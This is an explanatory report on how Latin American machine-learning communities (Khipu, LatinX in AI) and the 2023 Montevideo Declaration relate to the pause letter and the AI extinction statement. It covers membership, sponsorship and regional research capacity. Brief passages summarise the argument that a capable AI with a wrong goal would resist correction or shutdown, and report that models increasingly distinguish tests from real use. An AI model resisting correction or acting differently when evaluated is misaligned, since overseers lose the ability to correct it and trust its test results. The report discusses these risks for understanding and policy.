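# How Latin American Machine Learning Researchers Weigh AI Risk and Regional Research Capacity

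## Background: the organisations, the documents and the dates

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. Latin American researchers in the field have built organisations of their own since 2018, and in March 2023 a group of them set out a shared position in the Montevideo Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and its Impact in Latin America. They urge governments and companies to make AI serve people, and to develop it with Latin Americans and not merely from their data. Within three months, the signatories of two much better-known texts, both from organisations in the United States, had warned that advanced AI might escape human control or end humanity. The region's researchers have had to weigh these warnings against the concerns raised in Montevideo.

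### Khipu and LatinX in AI

Khipu, the Latin American Meeting in Artificial Intelligence, is a week of lectures, coding sessions and research posters held every two years. A nonprofit of the same name has run it since 2024. The name comes from the knotted cords with which Andean peoples kept records. The organisation says in *About KHIPU.AI* that it has trained more than 1,200 students and researchers at four meetings and supported over 30 smaller local events, called KHIPUx, in ten countries. The organisers took the idea from the Deep Learning Indaba, a similar gathering in Africa. According to Khipu (2021), many panellists at the first meeting complained that the region's researchers "just don't know each other".

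*LatinX in AI research* (Banda, Ruiz-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) describes LatinX in AI as a volunteer-run organisation that dates from 2018 and aims above all to get more Latinx professionals into the AI industry. It is best known for its workshops at the big machine learning conferences, most recently a full day at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2026, according to ICML's *LatinX in AI Workshop*. Its founders worried about bias in AI systems and about Latinx workers' jobs, and they argued, in ICML's *LatinX in AI Social*, that under-represented groups have little control over where the technology goes. The people involved include students in Córdoba and engineers in California, who don't all face the same constraints.

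### How developers train and adapt a language model

Much of the argument about Latin American research is about money, and the cost depends on the stage of model development.

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next. Its predictions depend on its weights, or parameters, which are numbers that set how strongly the units of its neural network act on one another. A large model has billions of them. Developers start with random weights and run the model on existing text. After each prediction, they compute a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.69 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have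 reduced the penalty. After billions or trillions of examples, the model is good at continuing text, which requires a good deal of grammar and factual knowledge.

Developers call this stage pre-training, and its product a base model. Pre-training is the expensive stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for governments with contributions from more than 100 independent experts, estimates that it takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. These estimates rest on evidence from before December 2025, and the report notes that outsiders know little about how most advanced models are developed, so the figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

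Training lowers a model's average penalty over the whole collection of text. A language that makes up a thousandth of the collection contributes roughly a thousandth of the total penalty, so errors in it barely affect the average. Among Latin America's languages, Spanish and Portuguese are far better represented than Quechua or Guaraní, but English dominates the collections, and models tend to perform worse in other languages.

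A base model only continues text, so developers use post-training to turn it into something people can use. The most common technique is fine-tuning, which repeats the pre-training procedure but starts from the finished weights and uses a smaller, specialised set of data, such as a few thousand questions with good answers or a large body of radiological images. In another technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Post-training needs far less computing power than pre-training but much more labour, much of it data labelling, and firms often contract this work across borders. The signatories of the Montevideo Declaration want Latin Americans to take part in research and development, not merely supply raw data and manual annotation that adds little value.

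Distillation is a cheaper route, in which developers train a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, which is plausibly within reach of a university group. Because distillation needs a stronger model to copy, it can narrow the gap with the leaders but can't put anyone ahead of them.

Whether a group can adapt a model on its own terms also depends on what the original developer releases. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, run it and fine-tune it, and the developer cannot recall it afterwards. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives users access over the internet, through an interface it can alter, reprice or shut down. A laboratory in Lima or Montevideo that pre-trains its own model has to settle for one much smaller than the leading systems, so it will usually adapt somebody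 else's open-weight model or rent access to a closed one. Every answer an adapted model gives also uses computing power, and the "reasoning" models that have driven much recent progress use considerably more because they write out intermediate steps before they reply.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In the letter, dated 22 March 2023, the signatories call on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The American company OpenAI had released GPT-4, its newest model, eight days earlier. Such training runs were the most expensive, so the pause applied to a handful of rich firms and to nobody in Latin America. It was to be public and verifiable and to include every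 key developer, and governments were to impose it if the firms could not agree on one quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large concentrations of computing power, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. They did not ask anyone to stop AI research in general.

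They feared propaganda, the automation of jobs, "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace people, and losing control of civilisation. The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. It has gathered 31,810 signatures, and the institute offers translations into French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese but lists none into Spanish. No general pause followed. In 2025 the institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. About 134,000 people have signed that call.

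The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the extinction statement on 30 May 2023. In a single sentence, the signatories hold that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement includes no probability, date or proposed measures, which is presumably why so many people could sign it, among them the heads of the AI developers OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world. Several signatories had taken part in Khipu. Bengio and Ian Goodfellow had lectured at its first meeting, and Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had given the keynote at the closing event in Montevideo less than three months before the statement.

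Extinction risk here means the possibility that future AI systems, much more capable than those of 2023, could threaten the existence of the human species. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, both of which the pause letter cites, make roughly the following argument. Developers build systems that plan and act better than people do, but cannot specify exactly what those systems should pursue, or check what they do pursue. For almost any goal, a system will achieve more if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have reason to resist correction, and might succeed.

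The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Extinction is the worst possible outcome, but someone can take loss of control seriously while doubting that it would kill everyone. According to the report, which draws on evidence up to late 2025, existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working without supervision. The report also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which makes test results less reassuring.

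Objections came the same day. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who called the talk of monsters a distraction from what AI firms were already doing, which was taking data, burning energy and spreading bias. One of Bender's own papers, on the dangers of large language models, comes first in the pause letter's list of supporting research. Her objection concerns attention and motive and does not address the steps of the argument. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had said in the press release announcing the statement that governments and industry must deal with both immediate harms and the threat to human existence. Whether they can do both is a practical question, and it is more pressing in a region with few researchers and little money.

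### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2018 | LatinX in AI begins |
| 11–15 November 2019 | Khipu holds its first meeting, in Montevideo |
| 10 March 2023 | Researchers present the Montevideo Declaration at Khipu's closing event |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | Date on the pause letter |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
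| 3–4 October 2024 | Ministers meet in Montevideo and issue a declaration of their own |
| 10–14 March 2025 | Khipu meets in Santiago, Chile |
| 5–9 April 2027 | Khipu plans to meet in São Paulo, Brazil |

The Montevideo Declaration predates the pause letter by twelve days, so it can't have been a Latin American answer to it. In KHIPU's *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence in Latin America* (2025), the organisers say the motive for the declaration came from a survey of participants, a few days before the meeting, on why the region's cultural diversity matters for AI. Fundación Vía Libre (2023), an Argentine digital-rights group, had published the text by 14 March, the day GPT-4 came out.

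Some people signed after the documents' own dates. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, dates his signature on the pause letter to 29 March, a week after the letter's own date. People could still sign the declaration long after the meeting, and KHIPU linked to the form on its page for the 2025 edition. Some of the declaration's later signatories may well have read both warnings before signing.

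### Two texts from Montevideo

Two declarations on AI are named after Montevideo, and they are easy to confuse. Researchers wrote and signed the March 2023 declaration. Ministers and senior officials from Latin America and the Caribbean issued the other, the *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024), at their second summit on the ethics of AI, on 3 and 4 October 2024. The subtitles are also similar, as the first refers to AI's impact on Latin America and the second to its impact on "our society".

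Their authors were doing different things. The researchers had no power to decide anything, so they set out principles and urged governments and companies to follow them. The ministers approved a regional roadmap covering regulation, skills and work, vulnerable groups, the environment and infrastructure, and handed it to a working group of governments, with support from UNESCO and CAF, the region's development bank. They thanked both bodies and the governments of Chile and Uruguay, and did not mention the researchers' text. They also resolved to meet every year, though the next summit took place only in June 2026, in Santo Domingo, as the OECD's policy catalogue records under *Declaración de Montevideo*. Here "Montevideo Declaration" always means the researchers' text of 2023, and the ministers' text is "the 2024 ministerial declaration". (There is a third, CEPAL's *Montevideo declaration.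 Building together in the digital age* (2022), from the UN's economic commission for the region, but that one concerns digital policy at large.)

The people who signed the researchers' text are on record as agreeing with it. We can only guess whether others who have attended Khipu lectures or presented posters at LatinX in AI workshops agree too. The text also predates both warnings and contains no sentence on extinction. What views do these researchers share, and what is the evidence?

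## Who belongs to Khipu and LatinX in AI, and who pays for them

Much of the evidence about shared views comes from people who attended a Khipu meeting or take part in LatinX in AI, so it matters how they came to participate. People apply to attend Khipu, which has no ordinary membership. Reviewers reject most applicants, and sponsors cover the costs of those accepted. LatinX in AI doesn't select participants this way, but it mostly meets at conferences that are expensive to reach from Latin America.

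### How Khipu filled its first meeting

For its November 2019 meeting, Khipu received 1,030 applications, 967 from students and people in industry and 63 from university faculty. At least two independent reviewers assessed each one in an anonymous process. The organisers favoured applicants who lived in Latin America, partly because space was limited and partly because people in the region had fewer chances to attend such events. They admitted 203 applicants, or 19.7%.

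The 203 people who got in through open competition made up only 61% of the 332 participants. Another 75 came through sponsors and partners, 37 were speakers and 17 were organisers.

Selection roughly doubled the share of women, from 18.7% of applicants to 37.5% of participants. If women were also 37.5% of the 203 admitted applicants, about 40% of the women who applied got a place, against about 15% of the men. The participants were less representative of Latin America in ethnicity than in gender. White people were 48.8% of participants but 36.1% of the region's population, and people of mixed descent were 24.4% of participants but about half of the population. The organisers put these ethnic gaps down to who had applied.

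The meeting cost US$238,861, or about $720 per participant and $1,180 per admitted applicant. Travel and hotels took 43.8% of that, and catering and networking events took 34.3%. Khipu is modelled on an African meeting, but travel within Latin America costs more. The organisers compared a flight from Mexico City to Buenos Aires, at about $850, with one from Cairo to Johannesburg, at about $450. They awarded 156 grants for travel or accommodation and met every request from students and academics based in the region. Students, academics and nonprofit staff paid no registration fee.

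### The meetings of 2023 and 2025

The second meeting in Montevideo cost a little more and drew more women applicants.

| | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $238,861 | $266,835 |
| Share spent on travel and hotels | 43.8% | 35.3% |
| Share spent on catering and events | 34.3% | 45.0% |
| Women among applicants | 18.7% | 28% |
| Women among participants | 37.5% | 41% |
| White people among participants | 48.8% | 35% |
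| People of mixed descent among participants | 24.4% | 24% |

The 2023 percentages for participants cover accepted applicants only, so the columns aren't strictly comparable, but the gender trend is still clear enough. If the assumption above is right, women who applied in 2019 were about 2.6 times as likely as men to get a place. In 2023 they were about 1.9 times as likely, and the organisers had less imbalance to correct because more women had applied. KHIPU warns that the ethnicity categories may mean something different in Latin America than in English-speaking countries, and a considerable share of people answered "I do not know" or preferred not to say.

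The organisers published no attendance total for 2023. Inria Chile (2023), the Chilean centre of France's public institute for computing research, put the audience at more than 300. Tryolabs' *Khipu 2023* (2023), a write-up by a Uruguayan AI company that has sponsored Khipu, reports 200 students from 13 countries. By Inria's figure, the meeting cost at most about $890 per person. Spending on catering and events rose from about $82,000 to about $120,000, while support for travellers fell from about $105,000 to about $94,000. Still, the organisers again paid for everyone who asked, covering travel for 115 people and accommodation for 126, all from Latin America.

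Reviewers in 2023 also followed rules about background, moving up applicants from fields such as philosophy, linguistics, law and molecular biology and flagging people from start-ups and small companies. Applicants from Colombia, Chile, Peru and Mexico did better than their numbers alone would predict. One successful applicant was a UN Development Programme laboratory in Guatemala, which was accepted because of its work with geolocated data, according to UNDP (2023). In *My experience at the Khipu 2023 conference*, Nanton (2023) calls the application process "remarkably simple". In the call for applications, KHIPU (2022) scheduled decisions for three weeks after the deadline.

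Still, the committee on diversity noticed that a large majority of applicants came from big cities and that some countries were barely represented. It also recommended using Spanish and Portuguese alongside English at future meetings, because the language barrier might be limiting who applied and how much participants learned. In *Khipu 2025*, a blog post about the Santiago meeting two years later, a participant reports that everything was still in English. The organisers had added automatic captions, which helped, but the participant would not recommend the event to someone who knows no English.

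English has practical advantages. Most machine learning papers are in English, many of the lecturers come from outside the region, and a meeting in Spanish alone would shut out many Brazilians. But using English also keeps some people from applying, and adjusting the scores can't help them. It probably deters more of the people whom AI models serve worst, such as speakers of indigenous languages for whom English would be a third language.

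Inria Chile's *The role of Inria and academia-industry collaboration in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that more than 800 people took part in the Santiago meeting's "various activities". That figure isn't comparable with the 332 of 2019, because the organisers opened the last day to the wider AI community in Chile. KHIPU's site for the next meeting advertises more than 500 selected attendees per edition, chosen from more than 1,000 applicants. This can't be a historical average, since KHIPU also says it has trained about 1,200 people over four editions, or about 300 per edition. It is probably the size the meeting had reached by 2025 and that the organisers intend to keep.

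### How many Khipus there have been

Accounts of Khipu differ on the number of editions because only some include the 2021 online series. After the first meeting, the organisers planned another but gave up on holding it in 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2021 they held monthly online meetings instead, with conversations, talks on applications and a closing mentoring session (KHIPU, 2021). Those who count only in-person meetings, such as Inria Chile, call 2023 the second edition and 2025 the third. In *About KHIPU.AI* the organisers also count the online series, for a total of four.

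Khipu has never met in two consecutive years, although it was originally planned as an annual meeting. KHIPU's *Latin American Meeting In Artificial Intelligence*, the page for the 2023 meeting, still calls it annual, as does the UNDP's account of that year. The meeting in São Paulo in April 2027 will be the fourth in person and the fifth by the organisers' count. Applications have closed. For the first time, the programme includes a two-day start-up track at the same university, with technical sessions and a chance to meet venture capital investors.

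### KHIPUx

Khipu's organisers created KHIPUx to reach people who can't get to the main meeting or aren't accepted. They took the idea from IndabaX, the local offshoots of the Deep Learning Indaba. In the first call for proposals, KHIPU (2023) offered about $2,000 per event and preferred groups that combined their meetings. The ten events of 2024 drew more than 1,400 people in seven countries, but attendance varied widely. About 700 people came to one event in Bahía Blanca, Argentina, held alongside two established computing conferences, while a workshop in Uruguay on AI for farming had 15 participants.

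If every event received the $2,000, Khipu spent about $14 per participant on KHIPUx, compared with at least $720 at the main meeting. This comparison makes KHIPUx look better than it should, because local hosts and other sponsors paid the rest of its costs, and it offered a day of talks rather than a week of lectures and coding. Even so, the $20,000 was less than a tenth of the cost of the 2023 Montevideo meeting, and the KHIPUx events reached more people than all of Khipu's in-person meetings had by then.

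KHIPU now offers up to $5,000 for a larger event, covering at most half of its budget, and up to $1,000 for smaller activities such as reading groups and student hackathons. The small grants are meant for university groups outside the capitals, and one went to a symposium in Machala, a port city in southern Ecuador. Others have supported a meeting on AI and philosophy in Argentina and one on AI in multilingual settings at Mexico's national university. More than 4,700 people have taken part across the programme.

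The 2026–2027 call for KHIPUx accepts proposals in Spanish, Portuguese or English (KHIPU, 2026), which makes KHIPUx more open on language than the meeting it comes from. As conditions of funding, organisers must admit full-time students free, report back afterwards, and show a "clear commitment to ethical AI principles", as set out in Khipu's mission and in the Montevideo Declaration, which individuals signed in 2023.

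### LatinX in AI

LatinX in AI began nearly two years before Khipu's first meeting. Black in AI, a similar group for Black researchers, inspired it, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Strengthening AI Diversity*. Its aims include better representation at global conferences, mentoring, job openings, access to infrastructure and support for start-ups (LatinX in AI, 2024).

Volunteers run LatinX in AI, and its money goes through a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that takes donations for a project without charitable status. The sponsor is the Accel AI Institute in the United States. *Laura Montoya*, a profile published by data.org, names Montoya, a software engineer, as the founder of both. Sharing a founder with the sponsor is not unusual for a small organisation, but it offers less outside oversight than a separate sponsor would.

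The finances of LatinX in AI are harder to follow than Khipu's. Techqueria's *LatinX in AI*, a profile by a network of Latinx technology workers, directs supporters to a donations page on Open Collective, where groups publish their income. The charity's page there, *Accel AI Institute*, lists 24 contributors, and the gifts shown range from $46 to $400. Gifts of this size would barely pay for one flight to a conference. Black in AI is a better guide to what a full programme needs. With money from companies and foundations, it had paid for more than 600 people from over 40 countries to attend the NeurIPS conference. In June 2025, it announced in *BAI's NeurIPS Workshop and Travel Grant Program* (2025) that it was pausing both its travel grants and its workshop for that year.

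NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has included a LatinX in AI workshop since 2018, according to NeurIPS (2025). The format has stayed much the same, with a single day of invited talks, short presentations, posters, a panel and mentoring. The December 2024 workshop was in Vancouver, and remote participants could follow online. In *NeurIPS 2024* (2024), a volunteer mentions serving as its "visa chair" for a second time. A meeting in Montevideo would not have needed visa help on the same scale. The group returned to Vancouver in July 2025 for a workshop at ICML and went to San Diego for NeurIPS that December. Two days before the San Diego workshop, it took part in a joint event with Women in ML and Queer in AI at the conference's second site in Mexico City, listed in NeurIPS's *Closing remarks* (2025). Large machine learning conferences rarely come to Latin America. The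 group's next workshop was at ICML in July 2026.

Anyone may attend LatinX in AI events, but presenters are expected to "identify primarily as LatinX". Khipu's first criterion in 2019 was where an applicant lived. An engineer born and living in Houston with Mexican parents could present at LatinX in AI but would have had low priority for Khipu. A German postdoctoral researcher in Santiago would have had higher priority for Khipu.

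These criteria lead to different ideas of success. The founders of LatinX in AI blamed biased systems on the lack of Latinx professionals in the industry, and a Peruvian who takes a job in Seattle helps correct that. The same move is a loss for a university in Lima, at least until the emigrant sends back contacts, money or advice. The two communities overlap. Omar Florez, of LatinX in AI, brought a khipu made by someone in his home town in Peru to Khipu's first meeting, in Montevideo, and later joined its 2023 committee. But getting more Latin Americans into AI and doing more AI research in Latin America are separate goals, and a policy can advance one while setting back the other.

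Web searches turn up no statement by LatinX in AI on human extinction, though one may exist. Even if none does, that would be very weak evidence of the group's views on catastrophic risk, since it is made up of volunteers who arrange posters and mentoring.

### Sponsors and sovereignty

Khipu's organisers say its money "comes completely" from sponsors. Qwoted's *Khipu 2019*, an event listing, names the first meeting's sponsors. Google, its London laboratory DeepMind, Uruguay's state telecommunications company Antel, and the engineering faculty that hosted the event were in the top tier, and Facebook was lower down. At least five of the 20 listed sponsors are Uruguayan public bodies, so American firms were not the only funders. For 2023, KHIPU reports 20 sponsors, although its tiers add up to 22. The list of past supporters has since grown to include Apple, Microsoft, AMD and the French developer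 Mistral AI, along with Latin American companies such as Mercado Libre and Nubank. Google (2025) describes itself as a platinum sponsor of the Santiago meeting, where it demonstrated, among other things, an AI assistant for football tactics.

Sponsors get time on the programme and access to potential recruits in return. The 2019 KHIPU programme lists talks by DeepMind, Antel, the state electricity company UTE and the software firm ASAPP, and an evening for women in AI hosted by Google. For 2027 the organisers offer companies early access to participants' CVs, a careers fair, and guaranteed passes for their staff because ordinary applications are so competitive. Of the 33 speakers Qwoted lists for 2019, 11 were affiliated with Google or DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple or IBM.

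One objection is that firms on which Latin American countries depend help pay for Khipu, where researchers have asked for those countries to have more sovereignty over AI, meaning the power to set their own strategy and rules. The firms gain goodwill and early contact with the region's best graduates, whom they may then hire away. Google also gave participants free computing time in 2019, and a student who learns on one company's machines may well keep using them.

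Nobody seems to have published this argument against Khipu by name, but similar groups acted on a version of it. In May 2021 Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021) ended their sponsorship by Google after it dismissed Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the leaders of its ethical AI team. LatinX in AI did not sign their letter. VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship* reports that FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing, also suspended its sponsorship, and Inside Higher Ed reported a call for universities and conferences to refuse Google's money until the company accepted enforceable standards of research integrity. Khipu's organisers drew on FAccT's strategic plan for their diversity principles in 2023 but did not give up Google's sponsorship as FAccT had.

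The 2021 grievance was about Google's treatment of its staff and their research, not national dependence. But the three groups also asked the company to respect the "data and sovereignty" of Indigenous and minority communities. The reasoning also carries over, since people who may need to criticise a company are in a better position to do so if they don't depend on its money.

The organisers defend accepting sponsorship by saying, in their account of 2019, that the region has less venture capital, less investment by local companies and fewer well-funded research institutions than the main centres of AI. Without sponsors, the first meeting would have had to find about $1,180 for each applicant it admitted, and students who couldn't pay would have been the first to drop out. The organisers also hoped that famous visitors would persuade local governments and businesses to invest. They argued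 to corporate sponsors that a shortage of talent was perhaps the greatest obstacle to progress in AI, and that Latin America had talent to offer.

This last argument is a good pitch to recruiters, but it describes the region as a supplier of talent, much as the critics fear. Whether the trade is worth it depends on how many graduates leave who would otherwise have stayed, and on what they would have done at home. Khipu has not published figures on where its participants went afterwards, and many would presumably have emigrated anyway.

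There is better evidence on whether sponsors control what people say. At least once, sponsors did not stop participants from writing and presenting a declaration with demands on companies at a meeting that companies had paid for. Subtler influence is harder to rule out. Organisers who need to raise a quarter of a million dollars every two years may not schedule a session that would embarrass a donor, and no record would show it. At the Santiago meeting, a panel on research in academia and industry included Jeff Dean of Google and Nando de Freitas of Microsoft among its four speakers, and its moderator held posts at Apple and Princeton. The other two speakers came from a public university in Argentina and from Inria Chile, whose director, Nayat Sánchez-Pi, argued that public institutes take on valuable research that others can't.

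Khipu's organisers break down their spending by category but group sponsors only by tier, so an outsider can't tell whether Khipu would survive without Google. Publishing the size of each contribution would help answer that question more than any argument would. In 2019 the organisers raised 120% of the budget they needed, so they could have lost a sixth of their income and still held the same meeting. If Google and DeepMind together gave less than that, Khipu could have done without both.

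### What "collective" can mean

A four-person board oversees the Khipu nonprofit, and volunteer committees organise its meetings. A founder and volunteers run LatinX in AI. Neither organisation is known to have participants elect its leaders, and neither regularly polls the people it is quoted as representing.

The nearest thing to a poll is the survey that preceded the declaration. People from 44 cities and 13 Latin American countries replied, and most stressed that the region produces data for AI but has too small a part in developing it. However, the question was "Why is Latin American cultural diversity important for AI?", which takes the importance for granted. The answers are good evidence of the reasons participants thought of, but they don't show how many would have disagreed or how participants would have ranked diversity against other concerns, including the safety of advanced systems.

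The 30-odd KHIPUx events and their 4,700 participants are also an unreliable measure of support for the declaration. Every host since the 2026 call has had to show commitment to ethical principles like the declaration's, but those hosts could gain up to $5,000 by agreeing. Earlier hosts applied under different terms, and nobody asked the participants for their views.

A lecturer in La Paz and a laboratory head in São Paulo may both lack computing power and still disagree about whether to regulate AI tightly, take Google's money or worry about machines that escape human control. Some Latin Americans have organised around that last worry. LANAIS, a network with board members from Chile, Argentina and Brazil, works to make AI safety a priority in the region, and neither Khipu nor LatinX in AI speaks for it. The declaration of March 2023 is the main text from the region's machine learning community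 that named people have endorsed.

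## What the 2023 Montevideo Declaration says and who signed it

The Montevideo Declaration is about 500 words long, with a short preamble, seven points and a closing passage of proposals. It was written quickly. Khipu's organisers sent participants the survey on cultural diversity a few days before the meeting opened on 6 March 2023, and the finished text was ready to present by 10 March.

### From the survey to the text

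KHIPU does not report how many people answered the survey. The replies came from 44 cities, so at least 44 people answered, but there may not have been many more. The organisers add that over 90% of Latin Americans live in the 13 countries of the region from which replies came, but this does not show how many researchers in those countries replied.

The declaration includes the survey respondents' main complaint, that the region supplies data but has too small a part in developing AI, and their concern for diversity and fairness. It also covers jobs, environmental damage, national sovereignty and dangerous technologies. The organisers had not asked about these in the survey, so those points probably came from the drafters.

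It is less clear who drafted the declaration. KHIPU credits the writing to "over 200" participants, but a smaller group must have drafted it, since 200 people don't write 500 words together in a week. Fernando Schapachnik, a computer scientist at the University of Buenos Aires, may have been in that group. *Automatización y dependencia* (Massare, 2023), an article for the South American edition of *Le Monde diplomatique*, quotes him on what "we" had in mind when making the declaration. Schapachnik was then director of the Fundación Sadosky, a public-private body for computing policy in Argentina, which put the text on its website.

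The presentation took place at the Teatro Solís in Montevideo, during a free afternoon event open to the public and the press. The Uruguayan government had declared Khipu to be of national interest in a February 2023 resolution, and sent copies to the ministries of foreign affairs, education and industry (Presidencia de la República, 2023). The resolution endorsed only the week of tutorials and talks, because the declaration did not yet exist.

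That afternoon also included a round table on how and why to foster AI in Latin America. Luciana Benotti, a language processing researcher at the National University of Córdoba, chaired it, and the panellists were Peter Norvig, Jocelyn Dunstan, Fabrizio Scrollini and Sebastian Barrios. All but Barrios were on the list of prominent signatories that Fundación Vía Libre published four days later. Others in the theatre may have paid the declaration less attention. Carlos Mazariegos of the UN Development Programme in Guatemala photographed the event from inside, but his long account of the week for UNDP, which covers ethics and bias, does not mention the declaration. This is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to count everyone present as a supporter.

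### Service to people and human rights

In the preamble, the signatories describe themselves as people "initially" brought together by Khipu, who research and develop AI systems and know both their productive potential and the risks of unthinking growth. Their "we must" therefore refers to researchers and developers, or at least includes them. Khipu's organisers say the declaration was meant to urge governments and companies to act. *Proyecto de resolución* (Vargas Matyi, 2023), a draft resolution that reproduces most of the Spanish text, describes the declaration as addressed to the region's scientific community, which would in turn encourage governments and firms. Either reading is possible, since none of the declaration's points names an addressee.

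The signatories begin by asking that technology, and AI in particular, serve people. Better living conditions, work, health and general well-being "must be our priority". It would be very hard to show that anyone had breached this, because the maker of almost any product can name somebody whose life it improves, and the signatories don't say whose lives count or how to measure the improvement. A priority becomes visible only when someone gives something up for it, for instance when a hospital turns down a cheap diagnostic system because it works badly for rural patients. An outsider could check a decision like that, but the declaration contains nothing so specific.

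The human rights point has a legal basis because most Latin American states have ratified the American Convention on Human Rights. People whose government breaches it can bring a case to an inter-American commission after domestic courts have failed to provide a remedy. Companies are not parties to the convention, so the point applies to them only through national law.

The signatories also want AI to respect and represent cultural, geographic, economic, ideological and religious differences, among others, without reinforcing stereotypes or deepening inequality. Officials reused this list almost word for word in the *Declaración de Santiago* of October 2023. Representing differences can conflict with avoiding stereotypes. A model trained on a country's newspapers will reproduce how journalists there write about nurses and mothers, including their stereotypes.

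Researchers can at least test for stereotypes. A common method is to change "her" to "his" in a sentence such as "The nurse finished her shift" and compare the probabilities the model gives the two versions. A consistent tilt across hundreds of pairs is evidence of a stereotype, though a single pair is not. Mazariegos mentions EDIA, a project presented that week, which lets social scientists in the region run their own checks for discriminatory stereotypes in language models. It is still hard to agree on how much tilt is too much, and the signatories give no figure.

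### Suspending technologies whose risks are unacceptable

The third point begins by demanding that AI not harm people, "from its design" onwards, and that its environmental impact be as small as possible. A Brazilian site that republished the text on 17 March 2023 has "by definition" in place of "from its design", which makes the demand close to a tautology. The translation looks hasty, and the Spanish makes better sense. The signatories also want risk assessment and reduction to be part of the design process. An auditor could check this fairly easily by asking a developer for the assessment and looking at its date.

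In the declaration's strongest sentence, the signatories write that "we must" put in place instruments to prevent, detect early and even suspend the implementation of technologies whose risks are unacceptable.

"Implementation" could mean writing the software, as programmers often use the word, or putting it to use. The second meaning fits better because the signatories use the same word in the human rights point, where they are plainly talking about AI in use. On that reading, the sentence covers preventing a system's release, noticing problems soon after release, and suspending later use. It does not cover research or training, so it would not have stopped the training runs that "Pause Giant AI Experiments," published twelve days later, proposed halting.

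Suspension is also weaker than a ban because a suspended system can come back, though the signatories don't say what its developer would have to show first. The word "even" marks suspension as an extreme step. The Spanish text describes the risks with the subjunctive *sean*, a form used for things that may or may not exist, so the signatories don't commit to the view that any technology in use in 2023 was that dangerous. The Brazilian version has the indicative *são* and reads as if some already were.

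The signatories do not say how large or likely a risk has to be, or whom it has to affect, before it is unacceptable, and they name no authority to decide. Fundación Vía Libre, in its own commentary on the declaration, called facial recognition in public places a risk that several cities in the region had already run. If a city's cameras compared 100,000 faces a day with a list of wanted people and wrongly matched one in 10,000, they would falsely match ten innocent people a day. A police chief who catches two fugitives a week might find that acceptable, but the people stopped might not, especially if most of them have dark skin. Two signatories could agree on every number and still disagree about whether to switch the cameras off.

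Schapachnik has offered the fullest explanation of how it might work in practice. He told Massare he would like supranational regulation combined with a local regulatory agency, and cited the pharmaceutical industry as evidence that innovation and regulation can coexist. The comparison helps show that AI lacks clear rules about who must prove what, and to whom. Before a drug company may sell a medicine, it has to give a regulator trial evidence that the medicine is safe and works, and the regulator can withdraw approval later. Schapachnik wants something similar for AI, with validation before release, for instance for biases that people might find unacceptable. But this is one signatory's view, given to a journalist some weeks afterwards, and other signatories may have had something milder in mind.

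The signatories treat all technologies alike, but even with an authority in place, suspension would work better on some systems than on others. A government can order a company to switch off an online service it runs, or a ministry to stop using a product. Nobody can recall open-weight models, so governments would have to rely almost entirely on prevention and early detection.

The declaration is a page of principles and lacks the detail of a statute, but one sentence commits the signatories to the view that some AI systems should not be in use, whatever their benefits, and that someone should have the means to stop them. A company that releases products first and studies their effects later could not comfortably sign it. Benotti criticized OpenAI for releasing successive versions of ChatGPT in this way, telling Massare that this was not software for a refrigerator that suggests what to buy.

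In their report on the meeting, KHIPU's organisers nonetheless listed the declaration's main points as employment, creation with Latin Americans and sovereignty, and left out suspension. They probably chose the points that seemed most Latin American, though they might have avoided suspension because sponsors read such reports.

### Work, culture and who builds the systems

The signatories hold that higher productivity should lead directly to better working conditions and better jobs, especially for the most vulnerable people. As the labour market changes, they want priority given to reducing unemployment and insecure work through "proactive and effective" measures. Neither employers nor governments signed the declaration, though only they can make these changes.

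This point is in principle the easiest to check against data, because national statistics offices already publish figures on output per hour, wages and unemployment. But someone would first have to work out how much of a productivity gain came from AI. If a call centre handles 30% more calls with a chatbot, the signatories would want conditions there to improve, but they don't say by how much. A firm that raised pay by 1% and dismissed a fifth of its staff could claim to have complied with half of the clause.

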